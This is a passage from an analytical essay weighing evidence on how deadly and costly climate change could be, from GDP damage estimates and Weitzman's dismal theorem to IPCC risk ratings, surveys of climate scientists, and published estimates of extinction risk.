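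Bressler's estimate is close to the rule for extra emissions in a world already on course for 4.1 °C of warming, but not in one that limits warming to 2.4 °C. The rule's 1,000 tonnes of carbon become about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide when burned. Bressler found that every extra 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide cause one death in the 4.1 °C world, where each further bit of warming kills many more people than the last. In the 2.4 °C world, it takes 9,318 tonnes to cause a death, and the total by 2100 is 9 million deaths. For a billion people to die at 2 °C, the causes and later decades that Bressler left out would have to kill about a hundred times as many people as the heat and cold he counted.

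A billion deaths over a century would average 10 million a year, so the number is not absurd in itself. Carleton and colleagues project a similar annual toll from heat and cold alone in 2100, but with more than twice as much warming. A billion deaths would be horrifying, but would still not meet Kemp's definition of a global catastrophe.

The claim that 3 °C of warming by 2050 would kill more than four billion people has an even weaker basis. It comes from misreading a table in an appendix to *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), a British professional body, and the University of Exeter. The table defines how bad an outcome has to be to count as "limited", "severe", "decimation", "catastrophic" or "extreme". Warming of 3 °C or more by 2050 and more than four billion deaths are on the same row only because both count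 as "extreme", the first in the climate column and the second in the mortality column.

A clarification on the IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* web page compares the table to a hospital triage scale, on which a very high temperature and a failing organ might both be "critical" without one causing the other. The actuaries did not project deaths because they found too little research on how climate change, damage to nature and social breakdown could combine to cause mass deaths.

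But they did rate 3 °C by 2050 as "possible to likely", which is hard to defend. They put the recent rate of warming at 0.26 °C per decade. At that rate, the planet would warm from about 1.4 °C now to about 2 °C in 2050. To reach 3 °C by then, it would have to warm about two and a half times as fast.

### How much poorer would the world be?

Economists usually express the damage as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Trust and colleagues quote estimates compiled by the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors. With about 3 °C of warming in 2100, the estimated losses run from 2% to 44% of world GDP, and some other methods give up to 63%. The 2–15% that Burgess and colleagues cited for 2.1–3.5 °C falls in the lower part of this range.

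All these losses are relative to a world without further climate change. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, it would still be about 2.4 times its present size in 2100 even with a 44% loss. But whole regions might break down if the losses fell very unevenly.

The lowest estimates come from adding up damage sector by sector, an approach that William Nordhaus, the Nobel-winning economist who created DICE, helped to establish. According to Trust and colleagues, the 2% estimate leaves out 87% of the economy, on the assumption that climate change would hardly affect those sectors. But damage to the remaining 13% could spread much further than its share of GDP suggests, because even accountants who can work indoors during a heatwave need food, electricity and clients who can pay them.

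Other economists use statistics to compare how economies perform in hot years and cool ones. Their projections depend on whether warming lowers output once or slows growth every year. If warming lowers output by 0.5% and the economy then grows at its old rate, it will be 0.5% smaller in 2100 than it would have been. If warming instead takes half a percentage point off growth every year for 75 years, the economy will end up about 31% smaller. Economists can't easily tell which is happening from a few decades of noisy data.

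The estimates also depend on which temperature a study uses. Most studies compare places that are unusually hot with places that are not, which misses any harm that affects all countries at once, such as a rise in world food prices. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig, whose work is the source of the 44% estimate, used the average temperature of the whole planet and found much larger losses. They argue that global temperature is more closely linked than local temperature to damaging extreme weather. But with only one planet to observe, their method has far fewer independent data points, and other events in unusually hot years can distort the result.

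One of the most influential estimates turned out to be faulty. In *The economic commitment of climate change*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz used data from more than 1,600 regions to project a 19% loss of income by about 2050, regardless of future emissions. With high emissions, the projected loss reached about 62% in 2100. Other researchers found that the results depended heavily on Uzbekistan, where the economic data for the late 1990s were wrong. When they removed that country, the projected loss for 2100 fell from 62% to 23%. Critics also found that the study had understated its uncertainty, because neighbouring regions tend to have good and bad years together and so provide less information than independent regions would.

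*Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025, after its authors agreed that the changes were too large for a correction. Their revised estimate for 2050 was 17% instead of 19%, with a range of 6–31% instead of 11–29%. The 2050 estimate therefore changed little, but the most alarming figure for 2100 is now much less well supported. Before the retraction, the NGFS had built the original results into its scenarios for banks, and *Planetary Solvency* had included the 19% in its dashboard.

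Trust and colleagues argue that a prudent person should start with the highest estimate of economic loss and lower it only when evidence shows that it is too high. Their view of the burden of proof is reasonable when the stakes are so large. But the highest of many estimates is also the most likely to contain a mistake, as the retraction illustrates. It would be more prudent to look at the whole range and ask what would have to be true for the highest estimate to be right.

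The IFoA has also publicized a 50% loss of GDP between 2070 and 2090. This figure comes from an earlier paper, *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, and is based on reverse stress testing, in which actuaries start with the failure of a company and look for events that could cause it. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, and it can show that a 50% loss is conceivable, but not that it is likely or when it would happen.

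### Why small changes say little about extreme ones

Economic models usually contain a damage function, a formula that turns warming into lost output. To obtain the one in the 2016 version of DICE, Nordhaus fitted a curve to 26 published estimates, giving most of them very little weight. Bressler found that one of the most heavily weighted studies dated from 1992 and covered only the United States, and that deaths accounted for less than 5% of the damage in the model. The formula is

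loss of output ≈ 0.236% × T²

where T is warming in °C. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, proposed a different curve in *GHG Targets as Insurance against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012). It contains almost the same squared term, plus another that is negligible at first and grows extremely fast later.

| Warming | Nordhaus's curve | Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 2% | 3% |
| 6 °C | 8% | 50% |
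| 12 °C | 34% | 99% |

The two curves are so close at 3 °C that no economic data could show which is right. At 12 °C, however, Nordhaus's curve puts the loss at a third of output, which a growing economy would make up within a few decades, while Weitzman's puts it at almost all output. Weitzman chose his values at 6 °C and 12 °C by judgement, so his curve is no better supported by data than Nordhaus's, but it is easier to reconcile with the physical evidence. At about 12 °C, humid heat would become deadly in most places where people now live, and it is hard to see how they could still produce two-thirds of their normal output.

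Statistical studies have a similar problem. A country's average temperature varies by perhaps a degree from year to year, and after a bad year the country can usually import food, borrow money or ask its neighbours for help. The data therefore show how a society copes with a small shock while the rest of the world is working normally. They include no examples of 5 °C of global warming, or of a year when every country that could help was in trouble too.

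Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016) report in *The risk of climate ruin* that standard versions of the three leading economic models estimate a loss of only 1–5% of GDP at 4 °C of warming. They give these estimates little weight, because at such temperatures the models' assumptions determine the result and no data can test them. That is a good reason not to treat a 5% loss as reassuring, or a high-damage curve as evidence that a catastrophe will happen.

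### The dismal theorem

If nobody knows how bad extreme warming would be, a natural response is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions this sum is infinite. He called the result the dismal theorem. The argument goes like this:

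1. The distribution of possible warming has a fat tail, so very high temperatures become less probable only slowly. In a bell curve, which has thin tails, they quickly become almost impossible. Weitzman argued that scientists must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and that being unsure of the spread makes the tail fatter.
2. People's well-being, or utility, falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero. A simple function with this property is u = −1/c, where c is consumption as a share of its normal level. Each halving of consumption then hurts twice as much as the one before.
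3. As the possible warming increases, the loss of utility eventually grows faster than its probability shrinks. The expected loss therefore has no upper bound.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose warming has a 10% chance of exceeding 5 °C, and the chance of exceeding a given level of warming falls to one-eighth each time that level doubles. Suppose also that every 5 °C of warming halves consumption.

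| Warming | Chance of exceeding it | Consumption left | Loss of utility | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 10% | 1/2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 °C | 1.25% | 1/4 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 20 °C | 0.16% | 1/16 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 40 °C | 0.02% | 1/256 | 255 | 0.05 |
| 80 °C | 0.0024% | 1/65,536 | 65,535 | 1.6 |
| 160 °C | 0.0003% | 1/4.3 billion | 4.3 billion | 13,000 |

The expected loss must be at least as large as every number in the last column, because any hotter outcome would be worse. Those numbers eventually grow without limit, so the expected loss is infinite. With a bell curve centred on 3 °C and the same 10% chance of exceeding 5 °C, the chance of exceeding 10 °C would be only about 4 in a million. The numbers in the last column would then shrink towards zero, and the expected loss would be finite.

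Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should be willing to give up almost everything they have for even a slight reduction in the risk. In his reply, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but argued that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and utility has to fall to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society would make any sacrifice to avoid the tiniest chance of zero consumption. But people accept small risks of death every time they cross a road, and governments spend modest sums on watching for asteroids.

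Nordhaus also objected that society can learn. If the climate turned out to be extremely sensitive, people would find out over several decades and could cut emissions much faster than planned. This objection is strong when the danger builds up slowly, but weaker for ice sheets or ocean currents that may already have passed a tipping point by the time people notice. It also assumes that governments would act on what they learned.

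Another difficulty is that the infinity in the invented table comes from warming of 80 °C or more, which burning fossil fuels almost certainly can't cause and which nobody would survive. Consumption can't fall any further once everyone is dead, so extinction would be a finite loss unless we make the ethical judgement that humanity's survival has infinite value.

Weitzman did not take the infinite expected loss literally. Analysts can always get a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption or a maximum temperature, but the answer then depends on a cut-off for which they have very little evidence. The theorem is therefore a good argument against relying on a single best estimate of the damage. It can't be used to estimate how likely extinction is, because with a fat tail, the expected loss is infinite however small the chance of disaster.

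### What would an insurance regulator accept?

Bettis and colleagues avoid these infinities by starting from a different question: how large a risk of ruin is acceptable? Insurance companies already have to answer it. In Britain and the European Union, an insurer has to hold enough capital to keep its chance of ruin in any one year to 1 in 200. Large reinsurers, which insure other insurers, aim for a credit rating that corresponds to about 1 in 5,000. Over a century, these annual risks add up to

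1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 40% and 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2%.

They define ruin for the planet as 4 °C of warming, because the IPCC's fifth assessment rated all five of its main "reasons for concern" as high at that level. They concede that this threshold is disputable. A world 4 °C warmer might be terribly damaged without collapsing, whereas a bankrupt insurer is clearly ruined.

They then took the chance of ever exceeding 4 °C from an earlier modelling study. It depends on how much carbon people emit in total:

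| Total carbon emitted since industrialization | Chance of exceeding 4 °C |
|---|---|
| 500 billion tonnes | 0–27% |
| 1,000 billion tonnes | 0–41% |
| 1,500 billion tonnes | 5–53% |
| 2,000 billion tonnes | 18–69% |

Total emissions had reached roughly 500 billion tonnes when they wrote, and they quoted an estimate that countries' Paris Agreement pledges would lead to about 1,200 billion by 2100. They concluded that the world is running a larger risk than insurers are "prepared or allowed to run". Most of these ranges extend far above 2%, which is good support for "prepared" but not for "allowed". Regulators allow insurers a 40% risk over a century, and at 1,000 billion tonnes even the top of the range is about the same as that.

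The high figures are also out of date. At today's carbon dioxide level of about 430 ppm, the warming formula gives 4 °C only if climate sensitivity is about 6.5 °C. That is well above the IPCC's "very likely" range, so emissions so far can't plausibly create a 27% risk of 4 °C of warming.

But the comparison with a cautious insurer still holds with newer evidence. At the 600 ppm expected in 2100 under SSP2-4.5, the planet would eventually warm by more than 4 °C if climate sensitivity were above about 3.6 °C. A smooth curve through the IPCC's range for sensitivity gives about a one-in-four chance of that. This estimate is rough, because it counts only carbon dioxide and assumes that the concentration stays at 600 ppm for centuries, but it is more than ten times the 2% that a well-run reinsurer would tolerate.

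The limit on risk should arguably also be stricter for the planet than for a company, because an failed insurer's customers can turn to another one, and a regulator can allow occasional failures since they don't all happen together. On the same rough assumptions, a 2% limit on the risk of 4 °C would mean keeping carbon dioxide below about 460 ppm. If the concentration keeps rising by 2.5 ppm a year, it will pass that level in about twelve years.

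## What do climate scientists agree on about severity?

Nearly all climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. The IPCC has concluded, with high confidence, that the warming already does serious and widespread harm. But there is no comparable agreement that it threatens human survival. The famous statement that 97% of scientists agree is only about the cause of the warming, though people often confuse these claims and take it to cover all three.

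### What the 97% figure measures

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, made the first well-known count in 2004. She analysed the abstracts, or short summaries, of 928 papers and found none that rejected human-caused climate change. A much larger count by John Cook and colleagues, *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), made the 97% figure famous. Volunteers rated nearly 12,000 abstracts. Two-thirds took no position on the cause of climate change, and 97% of the rest endorsed the view that humans are causing it. Cook's team also asked the papers' authors to rate their own work, and the 1,189 who did gave almost the same result.

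*Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (Lynas, Houlton and Perry, 2021) repeated the exercise for newer papers. It argued that a paper that takes no position should usually count as agreeing, since geologists don't restate their belief in plate tectonics every time they publish. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) surveyed geoscientists instead of reading papers. Agreement was lowest among economic geologists, who study deposits of minerals and fuels, but it had risen from 47% to 84% in ten years, according to *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved* (Harper, 2021).

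| Study | What it counted | Agreement that people cause the warming |
|---|---|---|
| Oreskes | 928 abstracts from 1993–2003 | 75% accepted it, at least by implication; none rejected it |
| Cook and colleagues | 11,944 abstracts from 1991–2011 | 97.1% of those that took a position |
| Lynas and colleagues | Random sample of 2,718 climate abstracts from 2012–2020 | 99.85% if silence counts as agreement, 99.53% of those that took a position |
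| Myers and colleagues | 2,780 geoscientists, 25% of those invited | 91.1% of those who answered the question; 98.7% of 153 confirmed climate experts |

The choice of search terms makes a small difference. Oreskes searched for "global climate change", according to *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005), a notice in the journal *Science*. Lynas and colleagues dropped the word "global" and found that the narrower search would have missed most of the sceptical papers they identified. Even so, they found only 31 sceptical papers in a collection of 88,125, using a random sample and a separate search for such papers.

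None of these studies measured agreement about harm. The raters placed papers on a scale from stating that people are the main cause of recent warming to stating that people cause less than half of it. The scale didn't cover how bad the effects would be. A scientist who expects a manageable 2 °C of warming and one who fears the collapse of civilization would both count towards the 97%.

The number of papers about the effects of climate change also doesn't show how severe scientists think it will be. About 1,200 of the abstracts in Lynas and colleagues' sample were about impacts, but the raters recorded only what each one implied about the cause of climate change, so a paper on birds migrating a week earlier could receive the same score as a paper on famine.

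### What the IPCC concludes about harm

The closest thing to an agreed scientific view of severity is the impacts volume of the IPCC's sixth assessment, published in 2022. Hundreds of researchers contributed to it, and governments approved its *Summary for Policymakers*. The *Summary* (Pörtner, Roberts and colleagues) concludes with high confidence that climate change has caused widespread losses and damage to nature and people. It estimates that 3.3 to 3.6 billion people live in conditions that make them highly vulnerable to climate change. Between 2010 and 2020, death rates from floods, droughts and storms were 15 times as high in very vulnerable regions as in the least vulnerable ones.

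*Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, a chapter of the same volume by O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, sorts the dangers into five "Reasons for Concern". For each one, it estimates the range of warming over which the risk rises from moderate to high, and then from high to very high.

| Reason for Concern | Becomes high | Becomes very high | Confidence in the "very high" range |
|---|---|---|---|
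| Unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs | Already under way at 1.1 °C | 1.2–2.0 °C | High |
| Extreme weather | 1.0–1.5 °C | 1.8–2.5 °C | Medium |
| Harm that falls mainly on vulnerable people | 1.5–2.0 °C | 2.0–3.5 °C | Medium |
| Total harm worldwide, in money, lives and species | 1.5–2.5 °C | 2.5–4.5 °C | Medium |
| Large-scale changes such as tipping points | 1.5–2.5 °C | 2.5–4.0 °C | Low |

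At 2.8 °C, about where current policies lead, the risks to threatened ecosystems and from extreme weather would both be very high. The other three risks would be between high and very high. In the previous assessment, only two of the five reached "very high" at any level of warming.

When the IPCC rates a risk "very high", it emphasises damage that people can't reverse or adapt to. The rating does not correspond to any number of deaths. The ratings assume that people do little to adapt, and they come from structured expert judgement, not a formula. More than 110 authors from almost 40 countries contributed, according to the Met Office's *Reasons for concern*.

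O'Neill and colleagues also looked at 127 "key risks", meaning risks that could become severe, and assessed what would make each kind severe worldwide. Most kinds would require high warming combined with very exposed or vulnerable populations, little adaptation, or both. By "high warming" they meant the outcomes of RCP8.5 or worse, which the world is probably not heading for. But water shortages, poverty and forced migration could become severe worldwide at only 1.5–2 °C of warming if people are vulnerable enough or adapt too little.

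Scientists' confidence is lowest for some of the outcomes that could kill the most people. In a hot and vulnerable world, O'Neill and colleagues have high confidence in severe risks to critical infrastructure, medium confidence in severe risks from deadly heat, and low confidence in a severe risk of armed conflict. They found too little evidence to attribute any armed conflict to climate change so far. Low confidence doesn't mean that the risk is small.

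The IPCC does not include human extinction among the risks it names, as MIT Climate's explainer points out. Pörtner and colleagues estimate extinction risk for plants and animals. Of the land species assessed, 3–14% would probably face a very high risk of extinction at 1.5 °C of warming, 3–29% at 3 °C and 3–48% at 5 °C. These figures, like past mass extinctions, are weak evidence about how likely humans are to go extinct.

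The IPCC's omission of human extinction is some evidence that its authors did not find a strong case for it in the literature. It is weaker evidence that the risk is negligible, because the IPCC assesses published research and few researchers have studied the question.

The detailed findings of the IPCC's 2022 report support the claim that many people would lose their livelihoods, homes or lives, with the poorest in most danger. Carbon Brief's *The IPCC's sixth assessment on how climate change impacts the world* quotes the report's warning of a closing window to secure a "liveable and sustainable future for all". A reader could easily conclude that the alternative is a planet on which nobody can live, but "for all" means the warning also covers a future that is unliveable for only some people.

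### What climate scientists expect

The IPCC does not say how likely each emissions scenario is, so journalists and researchers have asked its authors what they personally expect. In 2021, *Nature* polled scientists who wrote the physical-science volume, and *Scientific American* reprinted the results in *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021). *The Guardian* contacted everyone who had been a lead author or review editor since 2018, according to Table.Media's *Survey* (2024). *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed authors from all parts of the sixth assessment.

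| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Warming they expect by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, 2021 | 92 | 40% | 60% expect at least 3 °C |
| *The Guardian*, 2024 | 380 | 45% | 77% expect at least 2.5 °C |
| Wynes and colleagues, 2024 | 211 | 23% | 86% expect more than 2 °C; the median is 2.7 °C |

Almost half of the scientists in *The Guardian*'s survey expected 3 °C of warming, and only 6% thought the world would keep to 1.5 °C, according to Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 10 May 2024* (2024).

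More than half of the people contacted did not answer any of these surveys, and those who are most worried may have been more likely to reply. Wynes and colleagues reweighted their sample to match all IPCC authors by gender, continent and field, and the averages barely changed. Reweighting can't correct for differences in how worried people are. But the median estimate of 2.7 °C agrees with projections based on current policies, so the respondents do not seem unusually gloomy about warming.

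Scientists' agreement with the published projections doesn't provide much independent support for them, though, because climate scientists know the projections and may be repeating them. Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University, pointed out another limit after *The Guardian*'s survey. She wrote that how hot it gets depends largely on what people decide to do, and "We are not experts in that", as quoted by Common Dreams.

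The answers in Wynes and colleagues' survey also look more like quick guesses than worked-out forecasts. Half the respondents expected no more than 2.7 °C of warming, yet 58% gave at least even odds of reaching 3 °C, so some must have given both answers. The median respondent expected carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero in 2075. In the IPCC's scenarios, net zero in 2075 corresponds to less than 2 °C of warming, but most respondents expected more.

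All these figures are about temperature, but *Nature* also asked about harm. Of its 92 respondents, 88% (about 81 people) called global warming a "crisis", and nearly as many expected to see catastrophic impacts in their lifetimes. More than 60% reported anxiety, grief or other distress about climate change. Even if everyone who didn't respond disagrees, at least 35% of all the authors contacted think there is a crisis.

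This is good evidence that many of the people who know the physical science best are seriously worried, but much weaker evidence about the risk of global catastrophe. A respondent who expects to see "catastrophic impacts" may be thinking of a flood that destroys a city rather than a disaster that kills a quarter of humanity. Also, experts on clouds, oceans and ice wrote the physical-science volume, and most of them have no special knowledge of how governments fail or famines spread.

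### Emergency and extinction

Scientists' public declarations use stronger language than the assessments. In 2019, William Ripple and colleagues published *World Scientists' Warning of a Climate Emergency*, which more than 11,000 scientists signed. The signatories came from many fields, so their number shows broad concern among scientists. But the declaration wasn't a survey of climate experts, and the count doesn't show how many scientists declined to sign.

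The word "emergency" need not imply a threat to human survival. Timothy Lenton and colleagues gave it a definition in *Climate tipping points – too risky to bet against* (2019), a commentary in *Nature*:

emergency = probability × damage × (reaction time ÷ time left)

The first two terms measure the risk, and the ratio measures the urgency. Suppose it takes 30 years to cut emissions to net zero, and an ice sheet will pass its tipping point in 15. The ratio is then 2, so people can no longer act in time. If they had 60 years, it would be 0.5, and they could still prevent the loss. The damage in this formula can range from a submerged coastline to the end of civilization.

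In this sense, the IPCC's findings give good reason to call climate change an emergency. Several of its Reasons for Concern reach high or very high risk within the next few decades of warming, and replacing the world's power stations, vehicles and factories takes about as long. The findings don't support the claim that humanity is likely to die out.

*What lies beneath*, a report arguing that existential climate risk is understated, predicts in its summary that unless people cut emissions rapidly, climate change "will" have an outcome that meets Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. Neither the IPCC's conclusions nor the surveys of its authors support such a definite prediction.

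Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued nearly the opposite in an October 2025 memo. He wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, especially in the poorest countries, but would not lead to humanity's demise. Many climate scientists criticized the memo, largely because they thought it set up a false choice between cutting emissions and fighting poverty, when warming harms the poor most. That dispute is about priorities, so a scientist could reject Gates's advice and still agree with him about extinction. Swain's description of climate change as no existential threat to humanity suggests as much.

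Gates's view of human survival is closer to the IPCC's assessments than that of *What lies beneath*, but both are more definite than the assessments support. The IPCC has not concluded that human extinction is impossible, and it hasn't estimated the probability of a global collapse.

One scientist's account of what "scientists" think may also be unreliable. Wynes and colleagues asked IPCC authors to estimate the average answer of other IPCC authors, and found that their own views strongly predicted what they thought their colleagues believed. Someone who expects 4 °C of warming tends to think that this is close to the normal view, and so does someone who expects 1.8 °C, so either could tell a journalist in good faith that the field agrees with them.

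### Does the IPCC understate the danger?

Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that climate scientists tend to be too cautious. Scientists value restraint and demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They may also lose more credibility by predicting a disaster that doesn't happen than by failing to predict one that does. If everyone writing an assessment leans slightly towards caution, the assessment will too.

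*Reframing climate change assessments around risk* (Weaver, Moss and colleagues, 2017) also cites evidence that past assessments have understated effects more than they have overstated them. It attributes part of the problem to the way assessments describe probability. In the IPCC's vocabulary, an outcome is "unlikely" if its chance is anywhere from 0 to 33%. But people who plan for floods or regulate nuclear power usually worry about chances of 1%, 0.1% or less, and would regard a 33% chance of disaster as very high. The word "unlikely" may therefore lead policymakers to disregard outcomes that these planners and regulators would work to prevent.

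Assessments also concentrate on mature areas of science. This makes them reliable on what they cover, but the worst outcomes often involve poorly understood processes, such as ice sheet collapse, or chains of events that run from the weather to the economy and politics. Weaver and colleagues wrote mainly about the US National Climate Assessment, but their argument applies equally to the IPCC.

The survey by Wynes and colleagues offers a small test of the "least drama" idea. If scientists hide their darker expectations in public, their colleagues should think them more optimistic than they are. Respondents expected net zero in 2075 but thought their peers would say 2070. They also overestimated their peers' optimism about removing carbon dioxide from the air, but did not significantly overestimate it about future warming. Wynes and colleagues call this weak evidence for the theory, and the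 five-year gap on net zero is small.

The IPCC's rising risk ratings may be better evidence that its earlier ratings were too cautious. In the Sixth Assessment Report, all five Reasons for Concern reach high or very high risk at lower levels of warming than in the Fifth. We would expect this if the earlier ratings had been too cautious, but also if they had fairly summarized what researchers knew at the time and the new evidence happened to be worse.

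Burgess and colleagues make the opposite criticism. They report that the highest-emissions scenarios, RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, make up roughly half of all scenario mentions in the impacts volumes of the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments. They argue that these scenarios are implausible. If so, the IPCC has been giving them far too much space.

Florian Jehn and colleagues counted something different and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In two papers, published in 2021 and 2022, they used software to count how often each level of warming appears in large numbers of documents. The titles state the findings: *Betting on the best case: Higher end warming is underrepresented in research* and *Focus of the IPCC assessment reports has shifted to lower temperatures*. Kemp and colleagues relied on this work when they told Burgess and colleagues that researchers study high warming too little given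 how likely it is.

Both counts can be right because a study can use a high-emissions scenario without examining high levels of warming. Suppose that 100 studies each model wheat harvests in 2050 under RCP2.6 and RCP8.5. Half of the scenario mentions would be of RCP8.5. But RCP8.5 warms the world by only a little over 2 °C by the middle of the century, so none of the studies would describe a world 3 or 4 °C warmer. A critic who counted scenarios would conclude that researchers were obsessed with the worst case, while one who counted temperatures would conclude that they had ignored it.

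Researchers model scenarios with very high emissions partly because the effects of warming are then easier to distinguish from natural variation. They also study warming of 1.5 and 2 °C because these are the Paris Agreement's targets, and so the temperatures that governments most want to know about.

Neither count measures how much attention the IPCC gives to catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues object that Burgess and colleagues confuse catastrophic outcomes with high warming, although a fragile society might collapse at a moderate temperature. A study can also use RCP8.5 to project a slightly smaller maize harvest without considering famine, war or government failure. The same objection weakens the evidence from Jehn and colleagues, because a hundred more papers on 4 °C of warming might still not cover whether societies would collapse.

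The IPCC's reports can exaggerate and understate the danger at the same time. Readers will expect too much harm where the reports present late-century damage under RCP8.5 without making clear how unlikely that scenario is. The reports also leave out some cascading failures because nobody can model them well, so readers will worry too little about the worst outcomes of more plausible emissions. These errors don't cancel out, because the first concerns what will probably happen and the second concerns unlikely but extreme outcomes. Burgess and colleagues fear that more work on extremes would crowd out work on likelier futures, but researchers would benefit from fewer studies of RCP8.5 and more studies of what happens when several things go wrong at 3 °C.

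The next assessment may correct some of this. The outline governments approved in 2025 gives a whole chapter of the physical-science volume to abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events. That chapter will cover the Earth system, so it could improve estimates of how an ice sheet or an ocean current might fail. The impacts volume would have to assess whether farms, trade and governments could withstand such a failure, and that will still depend on how much research exists.

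## What probability do experts give to extinction?

Only a handful of people have published a probability that climate change will cause human extinction or another existential catastrophe. Their estimates range from less than 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 1,000. They differ largely because some count only direct effects such as heat and hunger, while others add the wars and pandemics that a hotter climate might make more likely. All the estimates depend heavily on personal judgement.

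### The published estimates

The best-known figure comes from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). John Halstead, a researcher trained in philosophy, gave others in *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022), a book-length report written as supporting material for a book by MacAskill. The third set comes from *Climate change*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers.

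| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Halstead, direct effects | Extinction | All time | at most about 1 in 100,000 |
| Halstead, indirect effects | Existential catastrophe | Not stated | about 1 in 100,000; hard to get above 1 in 1,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, direct effects | Extinction | Not stated | less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
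| 80,000 Hours, indirect effects | Contribution to other existential risks | Not stated | about 1 in 10,000 |

Ord's figure covers unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, so it should be higher than an estimate of extinction alone. He also counts a catastrophe if the point of no return falls within the next hundred years, even if the last deaths come much later. This rule makes sense for climate change, because ice sheets and oceans respond to warming over centuries.

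### How Ord reached 1 in 1,000

Ord looked for ways warming could directly destroy humanity's future. He considered a runaway greenhouse effect, a large release of methane, and warming of 10 °C or more from burning most of the world's fossil fuel. He found each either very unlikely or survivable, since some regions would stay cool enough for civilization to continue. But scientists know little about a world that hot, so he could not rule out a catastrophe. His 1 in 1,000 estimate seems to be mostly an allowance for mechanisms nobody has identified.

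Ord describes his numbers as "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability" (quoted in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins), so his 1 in 1,000 for climate change could mean anything from roughly 1 in 300 to 1 in 3,000. He also gives nuclear war 1 in 1,000, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and artificial intelligence (AI) that does not share human goals 1 in 10. His total for all existential risks is about 1 in 6, and climate change makes up less than 1% of it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that Ord's estimate for climate change is too high.

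### The case for a much lower direct risk

Halstead thinks extreme warming has become much less likely, because clean energy is now cheap and people can extract only part of the coal, oil and gas in the ground. He built several models of how warming might kill everyone directly and struggled to get a risk above 1 in 100,000, even over all future time.

80,000 Hours makes a similar argument with more of the steps visible:

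1. The ground holds about 18,600 billion tonnes of carbon in fossil fuels, but the highest estimate of what people could ever extract is 2,860 billion tonnes.
2. Burning all of that would raise carbon dioxide to around 2,000 ppm and warm the planet by about 7 °C, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9 °C by 2100.
3. If the subtropical clouds also broke up, the total might reach 13 °C.
4. Even then, much of the land would stay above water and cool enough to live on, and people could still farm in many places. One expert guessed that hundreds of millions would die.

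Hansen's "practically uninhabitable" world would require people to burn at least 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly twice the highest estimate in this argument of how much they could extract. If that estimate is right, people couldn't create such a world by burning fossil fuels alone.

It is still hard to get from "very unlikely" to "less than 1 in 1,000,000". Suppose there is a 1% chance that people burn all the fuel they can extract, a one-in-six chance that the planet then warms by more than 9 °C, and a one-in-ten chance that the clouds break up as well. The chance of reaching about 13 °C would be

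0.01 × 1/6 × 0.1 ≈ 1 in 6,000.

The 1% and the one in ten are invented, but with these numbers, putting the total risk below 1 in 1,000,000 would require being more than 99.4% confident that somebody would survive at 13 °C. The evidence about cool regions makes it reasonable to be highly confident, but perhaps not that confident, because nobody has studied such a world closely.

80,000 Hours also argues that unknown effects should mostly cancel out, because the IPCC considers it improbable that its separate lines of evidence are all wrong in the same direction. But that IPCC judgement is about climate sensitivity, which helps determine how far the temperature might rise. It doesn't cover whether farming and trade would survive the rise. The guide does acknowledge more uncertainty about rainfall and sea level than about temperature.

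The organization has thought less about catastrophes short of extinction. It guesses that even in the worst 1% of scenarios, climate change is extremely unlikely to cause more than a billion premature deaths, and that the deaths would probably be spread over about a century.

### How much do indirect effects add?

Halstead's estimate of the indirect risk depends mainly on war between great powers. He argues that the conflicts that researchers have linked to climate take place mostly within poor countries that depend on farming. Great powers are more likely to fight over disputed territory or a shift in the balance of power. So he thinks climate change could cause a good deal of violence while adding very little to the risk of a war that ends civilization.

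80,000 Hours' argument for its 1 in 10,000 estimate is less convincing. It starts from the direct risk and guesses that the indirect risk is "at most a few orders of magnitude higher". But the two risks work through different mechanisms, so there is no reason to expect any particular ratio between them. A drought could make nuclear war more likely even if there were no chance of heat becoming fatal everywhere.

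The guide's figures have also fallen since 2022, when it gave about 1 in 10,000 for direct effects and 1 in 1,000 for indirect ones. The version that 80,000 Hours last modified in May 2026 puts the direct risk at least a hundred times lower and the indirect risk ten times lower. The assumed ratio of indirect to direct risk has therefore grown from about 10 to about 100.

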